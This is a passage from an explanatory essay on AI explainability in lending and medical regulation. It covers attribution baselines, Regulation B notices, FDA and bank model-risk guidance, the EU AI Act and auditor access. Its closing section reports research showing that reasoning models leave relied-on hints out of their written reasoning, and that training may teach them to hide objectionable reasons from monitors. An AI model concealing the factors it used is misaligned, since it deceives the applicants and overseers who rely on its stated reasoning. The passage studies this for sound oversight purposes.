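The accuracy requirement also affects the choice of attribution method. A letter based on SHAP with conditional sampling could cite a fact the model never received, which would break the rule that reasons relate only to factors actually scored. Lenders must list suppressors that were principal reasons, even though suppressors don't predict repayment by themselves. The commentary requires lenders to disclose an actual reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

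### A baseline in the regulations

The commentary also comes close to settling which baseline a lender should use. In a scoring system, the lender can select as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants who barely passed or of all applicants. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results.

In B's example, only people with a stable income and low debt pass. Compared with them, she falls short by 30 points on debt and by nothing on income. Compared with the average applicant, she also falls short only on debt, whichever sampling method the lender uses, so all of these comparisons give debt as the reason. The income letter uses a baseline that the commentary does not mention. With that baseline, nothing counts against her, so the letter could not give a reason.

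The two accepted methods can give different results. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 25 for payment history. Compared with the averages for all applicants, say 30 and 40, her larger shortfall is in payment history. Compared with the averages for applicants who just passed, say 40 and 35, it is in income. A lender that scores only two factors would probably name both, but one that scores 20 factors and gives four reasons could produce a different list under each method, and either list would be lawful.

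The commentary assumes a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. A neural network has no such points, so the lender needs an attribution method to create them. It is unclear how anyone would show that the results are substantially similar to a scorecard's, since there is no scorecard to compare them with.

The table gives a likely assessment of each letter. No court has ruled on these examples.

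| Letter to B | European standard in CK's case | US Regulation B | Use in contesting the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income added 30 points, debt made no difference | Probably fails | Fails, because it gives no reason for the refusal | Directs her away from the entry she should check |
| Debt cost 30 points, income made no difference | Might pass with the data used, the cut-off and the comparison | Passes | Directs her to the right entry |
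| Low debt would have led to approval | Probably passes if it says how low | Passes here | Directs her to the right entry and shows what would change the result |

A counterfactual letter would not always meet legal requirements in the United States. If either a lower debt or a longer payment history would have been enough for approval, a bank that mentioned only one of them might be leaving out a principal reason for the denial.

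### The circulars on complex algorithms

Some lenders may not know why their own model refused an applicant. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that this is no defence, and that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that explanations computed after the fact only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which the bureau thought might be impossible for less interpretable models.

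The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. The bureau wrote that if a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. The same was true of "purchasing history" if the lender had cut a customer's credit limit because of the kinds of shop she used. Attributions risk being too vague in the same way, because developers often combine hundreds of inputs under a few broad labels before showing them to anyone.

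The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal has a limited practical effect because the circulars were policy statements that created no legal duties of their own, and most of what they required came from the statute, Regulation B and its commentary. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) does not list notices of refusal among the changes.

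The main loss is the footnote on validation, because neither the regulation nor its commentary mentions explanations computed after the fact. A court could still reach the same result, since a lender that has never tested its explanations would struggle to show that its reasons are accurate. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) also warns that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

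The 2026 amendment does weaken applicants' position in another way. From 21 July 2026, Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, under which a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. An applicant who learns from her notice that a model penalised her neighbourhood can still question the accuracy of the data, but she can no longer use Regulation B's effects test to challenge the penalty itself.

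### Matching methods to legal requirements

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) examines what legal scholars expect of explanation methods under the GDPR. It treats comprehensibility as a legal condition for a valid explanation and a prerequisite for using other rights, rather than as a matter of good design. By that standard, a chart of 20 SHAP values could be unlawful if the person affected can't understand it, even if every value is correct.

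*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods that work with any model by how well they could satisfy the AI Act. A legal expert grouped the Act's requirements by who receives the explanation and what it covers, such as one output or the whole system. For each requirement, the team recorded whether faithfulness, robustness (whether small changes leave the explanation intact) and complexity were each mandatory, desirable or unspecified. They then ranked the methods by comparing these results with each method's known properties.

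A bank could use such a ranking to rule out unsuitable methods, but not to decide which letter to send to B. The income letter and the debt letter would have the same rank because they use the same method, Shapley values computed exactly from the same model. Yet only one of them misleads her, because of a baseline that somebody at the bank chose. A legal test would have to examine the individual explanation, including what it compares the person with.

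### Whether an imperfect explanation is better than none

These problems suggest that rights to explanation may be mostly a formality, and CK's case supports this view. More than five years after winning a final judgment over a €10 phone contract, she was still waiting for an adequate explanation, and few people would have persisted for so long. A company that sends plausible attributions, even wrong ones, may also face fewer complaints than one that admits it does not know the reasons for a decision.

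The strongest reply is that human decisions do not meet a higher standard. A loan officer may also come up with his stated reasons after the decision and leave out what influenced him. *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, by a team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommends holding AI systems, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one people meet. It warns that badly chosen demands for explanation could hold back useful systems without making anyone accountable.

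American courts have also described the duty to give reasons as a way to prevent discrimination, because lenders who know they will have to explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. For this to work, lenders need only believe that a false reason might be discovered. The deterrent would be weak if lenders could pick the most innocent-looking of several accurate attributions.

An imperfect explanation is still useful for finding errors in a record. Suppose incorrect entries caused 50 of a bank's refusals last year, and the bank's letters correctly identified the error in 40 of those cases. Those 40 people would know which of the 20 facts in their record to check. The other ten would be little worse off than with no letter, provided they could also see their full record. If they couldn't, a misleading letter could persuade them to stop looking for the error.

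An imperfect explanation is much riskier when applicants use it as advice. Applicant C, for example, could spend a year acting on an accurate attribution and still be refused again. The bank could prevent this by running the model once with his planned change. Neither the American rules on notices nor the European judgment expressly requires the bank to do so on request, though it would cost very little and give applicants an answer they could act on.

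## Heat maps as evidence when regulators review a system

Heat maps of single outputs give regulators little of the evidence they need. An official who reviews an X-ray network before hospitals can buy it, or checks how a bank manages its loan model, has to judge thousands of decisions, most of which the system has not made yet, whereas a letter to a refused applicant concerns only one. The official needs to know whether the system works for every group and at every site, whether it fails safely, and whether anyone could reconstruct a failure afterwards.

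A network that detects 90% of cases of a disease could be detecting 92% among nine-tenths of the patients and only 72% among the rest. A heat map cannot reveal this, because it doesn't show whether the output was right. The reviewer needs many patients from the smaller group whose diagnoses are confirmed. If the test includes 40 such patients with the disease and the network detects it in 36, the margin of error is about nine percentage points in either direction. With 400 patients, it is about three.

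Whether a system fails safely depends mostly on the checks built around the network. A network trained on chest X-rays will score an image of a knee, and an attribution method will produce a heat map for that score. Someone has to add a check that rejects the image or sends it to a radiologist, and the reviewer can test that check by submitting images of knees.

To reconstruct a failure, investigators need the exact input, the version of the network that was running, its output, and a record of what people or machines did next. After the kind of crash Winfield had in mind, investigators with the saved images and weights could compute any heat map they wanted. Without that data, they would learn little from a heat map the car had stored at the time.

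Looking at maps one by one is also an inefficient way to search for faults. If a network relies on a shortcut in 1% of images, a reviewer who looks at 20 randomly chosen maps has an 18% chance of seeing at least one such case. She would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance. If the company picks the 20 maps, it may leave out all such cases.

### Maps as leads

Heat maps can still help a reviewer decide what to test. DeGrave and colleagues' maps of COVID-19 detectors highlighted the tokens that mark left and right on X-rays, and swapping the tokens then showed that the detectors used them. Before applying for approval, a company could list every unexpected feature that its maps marked and report what happened when it edited each one. If a map was wrong, the company would only have run an inexpensive test it didn't need. The results of the edits are the evidence, and the reviewer can repeat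 the edits to check them.

The absence of suspicious maps is much weaker evidence. Even if every map highlights the lungs, the system may still be using a shortcut such as the reversed colours at Mount Sinai.

Elangovan and Ting want companies to name the attribution method in their regulatory submissions and to check claims about stability with several methods. They point out that two approved devices could make identical predictions but show doctors contradictory reasons because their makers chose different methods. These proposals are a sensible minimum, but a reviewer could not reproduce a map from the method's name alone. The reviewer would also need the baseline or the layer, the display settings, and an account of how the company selected its examples. The selection of examples matters because, according to a review they cite, one in three studies of explanation methods relies only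 on anecdotal evaluation.

### Medical devices in the United States

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes what the agency would like to see in applications for AI devices. The draft is not binding. The agency uses "should" to mark a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take a different approach that satisfies the law. In July 2026, the FDA website still listed the document as a draft.

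The agency treats transparency and bias together, as concerns throughout a device's life. It wants manufacturers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits patients of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly. The draft has sections on labelling, risk assessment, data management, validation, performance monitoring and a public summary. An appendix gives an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model. No section or appendix specifically addresses explaining individual outputs.

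Transparency in this sense mainly means information about the device. For a doctor deciding whether to use a network on an 85-year-old woman, the network's results in women over 80 are probably more useful than a heat map of her X-ray.

An opaque device can also reach the market through premarket notification, a common route in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. An AI device can be equivalent to a device without AI if, among other conditions, both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's draft guidance imposes no requirements, although Elangovan and Ting write that it "requires" explainability in proportion to clinical risk.

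### Banks in the United States

American bank regulators were supervising models long before neural networks became common in lending. Their main guidance, from April 2011, was known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It relied on something close to explainability, though it never mentioned explainability in the modern sense. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), staff who used a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions when the outputs did not seem to make sense. That is much harder with a network whose assumptions nobody can list than with a scorecard that gives points for each fact.

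On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank validates a model by checking whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. For the design check, the regulators accept that studying a model's theory may be impractical and suggest alternatives, such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A summary of SHAP values would presumably count as an interpretability measure. Benchmarking involves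 no explanation, so a bank could follow the guidance without producing heat maps.

The regulators do not mention checking whether an interpretability measure is faithful to the model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) addresses this check for the notices that lenders send to refused applicants, and describes how lenders can validate an explanation technique in the context where they use it. The bank in the earlier examples could test its software on a formula with known interactions, like the one that scored applicant B, to see whether the software gives the expected reasons.

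The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. It covers other AI models, including conventional networks that score loan applications. Regulators excluded the newer systems despite having concerns about them. The OCC's spring 2026 risk report listed a lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

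### The framework for generative and agentic systems

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which US federal agencies now call "super intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that explainability is one of several factors in judging how risky a use is, along with the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, the system's autonomy and the sensitivity of its data.

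The framework described in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) defines explainability narrowly, as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties, such as the duty to tell refused applicants why. It places real-time credit decisions in the highest of its four risk tiers. A heat map over the words of an application would not meet this definition by itself, because a highlighted word is not yet a reason that a lender could put in a notice.

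Two other parts of the framework bear more directly on the reviewer's questions, and neither depends on knowing how the network works inside. A bank may define what a system is allowed to do in testable terms and treat activity outside that scope as a failure, even if the result looks reasonable, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists, among the things banks should consider, records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions and procedures to suspend a system or reverse what it did.

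### The EU AI Act

The AI Act will be more demanding, because its rules for high-risk systems are binding. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and describe its ability to explain its outputs "where applicable". A provider whose network cannot explain its outputs could argue that this last requirement does not apply.

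Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it and interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". A heat map is such a tool. But the article also calls for overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, and the experiments with clinicians suggest that heat maps do not reliably prevent this over-reliance. A hospital could therefore provide heat maps and still lack effective oversight. The best evidence of compliance would be a trial in which staff using the maps recognised the system's errors.

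Other articles cover the rest of the reviewer's list. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 15 deals with accuracy and robustness, including fail-safe plans. Organisations that use a system must generally keep its logs for at least six months. That may be too short in medicine, where a tumour that a network missed could go undetected for more than a year.

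Under the postponed deadlines, providers have until 2 December 2027 to prepare systems for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 to prepare AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### What an auditor has access to

An outside auditor may have much less access to a system than the company she is examining, and the kind of access she has determines which tests she can run.

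| What the auditor has | What she can do |
|---|---|
| Past inputs, outputs and outcomes | Measure performance by group and site |
| Permission to submit new inputs | Edit suspected features; compute occlusion, LIME and SHAP scores |
| The network's weights | Compute gradient-based maps; use the gradient to search for inputs that cause failures |
| Training data and development records | Find out where a shortcut came from; check which tests the company ran |

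Permission to submit inputs may be less useful than it sounds, because explanations use up queries quickly. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra queries per explanation and LIME needs 5,000, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026). Explaining 10,000 decisions would take 5 million queries with SHAP and 50 million with LIME. Changing one suspected feature in each of those decisions would take 10,000 queries. An auditor with a limited number of queries should therefore explain a small sample of decisions and use most of her queries to test the effect of changing suspected features.

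Auditors who cannot submit inputs to a system often train their own model to imitate its recorded decisions, and then explain that model. This approach also has the multiplicity problem. Rawal and colleagues show that the explanation can change with the choice of imitation model, so the company can dispute it.

Their own method, Rule of Thumb, works directly from the records. It looks for one function per feature, so that the sum

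C(x) ≈ F(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + G)

approximates the system's output C(x) as well as possible, even when a random selection of the features is missing. G is a constant, and F converts the total to a probability where necessary. The score of a feature is how much an observer should revise her guess about the output after learning the feature's value. Because the method needs no artificial inputs, a company cannot mislead it with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, although the company could still hand over a misleading selection of records.

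Rule of Thumb and SHAP can disagree even on whether an input raised or lowered a model's output. One model gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% probability of diabetes. Her age raised that probability according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. Both could be right. Changing only the age in her record might raise the output, while 30-year-olds might generally get lower outputs because of other characteristics associated with that age.

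Rule of Thumb can score facts that the system never received, so it can help show whether loan decisions vary with ethnicity. It cannot show that the model caused the pattern by using a particular stand-in for ethnicity. Rawal and colleagues also compared scores from Rule of Thumb and three other methods with passages that people had marked as important in court judgments. Rule of Thumb got 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62, compared with 0.47 for random scores. This test measures agreement with people's expectations, but an auditor is usually looking for cases where the model departs from them.

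*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. With access to the weights, they can search for failures systematically, study the network's internals and retrain it to see what it can do. The paper also argues that auditors should see documentation, code and data.

Access to a network's weights helps an auditor most with rare failures. She can use the weights to compute a gradient that leads to an adversarial example in a single step, whereas random guessing would hardly ever find one. She can also redraw the company's heat maps with a different method. But the weights would not have shown Zech and colleagues that their pneumonia networks did worse in Indiana, because they needed X-rays from Indiana to find that out. An auditor who has to choose should probably ask for test data from new sites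 and the development records before the weights.

Banks often face the same problem with their own vendors. The regulators acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and check its results against outcomes.

### Requiring interpretable models

Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched a model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Heat maps are not designed to reproduce the model's output. In one of her examples, the heat map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks much the same as the one for why it might show a flute.

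Rudin's proposal would often sacrifice little accuracy on records with a few dozen meaningful features, where readable models often perform nearly as well as black boxes. She points to a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical case from the 1990s, in which researchers compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simple readable model. The researchers nevertheless decided that the network was too risky to use, because another readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network had probably learned the same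 pattern, but nobody could check whether it had.

Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that adds up one curve per feature and a few for pairs of features. Its AUC was about 0.86 on a similar pneumonia dataset, slightly higher than that of a large collection of decision trees. A doctor could see the asthma term and remove it. This is more than a heat map offers, because the term is visible before the model is used on any patient and applies to all of them.

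The position is weaker for images. The patch-by-patch network in *MedicalPatchNet* had a slightly lower AUC than a conventional one. Given 1,000 pairs of patients, one with a condition and one without, it would rank about 98 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 89 for the conventional network. Whether the extra errors are acceptable depends on what the hospital gains from seeing the scores. The patches are also only partly readable, because a network still scores each one. For some tasks there is no readable alternative, as with Go, where nobody has written a set of rules that plays as well as AlphaGo.

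Regulators could reasonably require a company that wants to use a black box for credit or for predictions from medical records to build the best readable model it can first. The company would report the difference in accuracy between the two on data from a new site, and the regulator could then judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the loss of readability. People who see a model's weights can still overlook its mistakes, but a reviewer has more time than a doctor or a loan officer, so she should get more out of reading the model.

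### Relying on trials and monitoring

Other critics of post-hoc explanation draw the opposite conclusion and would accept black boxes without explanations. Boris Babic, a philosopher and statistician at the University of Toronto, wrote an editorial in Science with lawyers and computer scientists that warned against explainable AI in medicine. He told Proto (2021), a medical magazine, that a "bad explanation is worse than no explanation at all". He mainly objects to fitting a second, simpler model to a black box's outputs, because the comforting account it gives people may have little to do with the original. He also thinks readable models can match black boxes only in some cases. Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), and recommended thorough validation as a more direct way to make sure a system is safe.

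This position fits the reviewer's questions best because a trial measures whether patients are better off, and can do so separately for women, older people and each hospital. Joel Dudley's point that many drugs are also black boxes is somewhat persuasive.

Software and its surroundings change more than a pill does. A developer may retrain the network, or a hospital may buy a new scanner. With language models, the supplier may update the model without the customer doing anything. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework recognises that validating such systems only once may be insufficient. A trial would then have to be repeated or replaced by monitoring.

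Monitoring can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a hospital sees ten patients a month with a certain disease, and a new scanner reduces the share that its network detects from 90% to 80%. After three months, the network would have missed about six patients instead of three, which could still be chance. After a year, it would have missed about 24 instead of 12, which would be hard to dismiss as chance, but about 12 extra patients would have gone undetected. If someone had suspected that the network was sensitive to the scanner, a test with a few hundred images could have revealed the problem before the hospital switched.

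Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a system handles n cases without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, and those cases have to resemble the ones the system will handle in use.

A bank that approves 700 of 1,000 loan applicants will learn how many of the 700 default, but not how many of the 300 it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly rejects people from one neighbourhood, its default figures may still look excellent. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, which would cost it some money. Otherwise, it has to examine the reasons for the refusals, and it can start with a readable model or an attribution.

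Trials and monitoring should therefore carry most of the weight in medicine, where outcomes usually become known, and somewhat less in credit.

### Keeping explanations as one control among several

Matt Turek, who led DARPA's programme on explainable AI, told Proto that a provisional explanation could be useful if users knew its limits. Financial supervisors have taken a similar view. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, say that current explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They reviewed six sets of guidelines on model risk from five countries and found that only a couple explicitly mention explainability, though many provisions assume it. Such provisions would be difficult to meet with complex AI models.

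They suggest accepting less explainability in exchange for better performance instead of banning these models, provided that other safeguards limit the damage. For example, when banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, a regulator can set an output floor, or minimum result, without having to understand the network. If a standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 70%, the network cannot reduce the requirement below $70 million, however mistaken it is.

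The paper also summarises advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Insurers could allow a complex system only if it is used with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the limits of those tools. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, they could consider a simpler model. A system that cannot be trusted under unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or hand over to a person. An insurer could also keep a traditional model for setting prices and use the complex model only to find cases where the traditional one may be wrong.

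Heat maps could end up replacing the other controls. Producing 20 of them is cheaper than collecting X-rays from three more hospitals, and they look more impressive in a presentation. A reviewer can guard against this by approving the system only if the other evidence would justify approval on its own. The maps may still have been worth making, because they may have led the company to some of that evidence.

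This third position is the most workable for existing systems but also the easiest to abuse, since almost any company can claim to follow it. It needs a rule that an explanation counts as evidence only when presented with the test it led to. For new credit models, Rudin's position seems the better starting point.

### Written reasoning as a record

If a bank uses a reasoning model to assess applications, the steps the model writes out look like the record a reviewer wants, in plain language and with no colours to interpret.

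Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning is complete in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Current models may do better or worse, but the result shows that a model can use a fact and leave it out of a detailed account of its reasoning. For example, a model reviewing a loan application could rely on the applicant's neighbourhood but write only about her income.

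Written reasoning may be more informative when the model can't do a task without writing out the steps, because the text is then part of the calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring this reasoning for that reason, but warns that changes in training could make it less reliable. For example, if developers penalise a model for writing down objectionable reasons, it may learn to omit them.

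A reviewer can test this text as she would a heat map. If the reasoning cites low income, she can raise the income and rerun the application, several times if the answers vary. She can also change facts that the reasoning does not mention, which is the only way to catch an omission.

For systems that take actions, regulators have better evidence in logs of what the system did. In October 2026, US regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit their AI agents' decisions, according to Reuters reporting in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). If the software around an agent logs the data the agent retrieves, the payments it makes and the approvals it receives, and the agent cannot alter the log, investigators can reconstruct what happened even when the agent's written reasoning is wrong.
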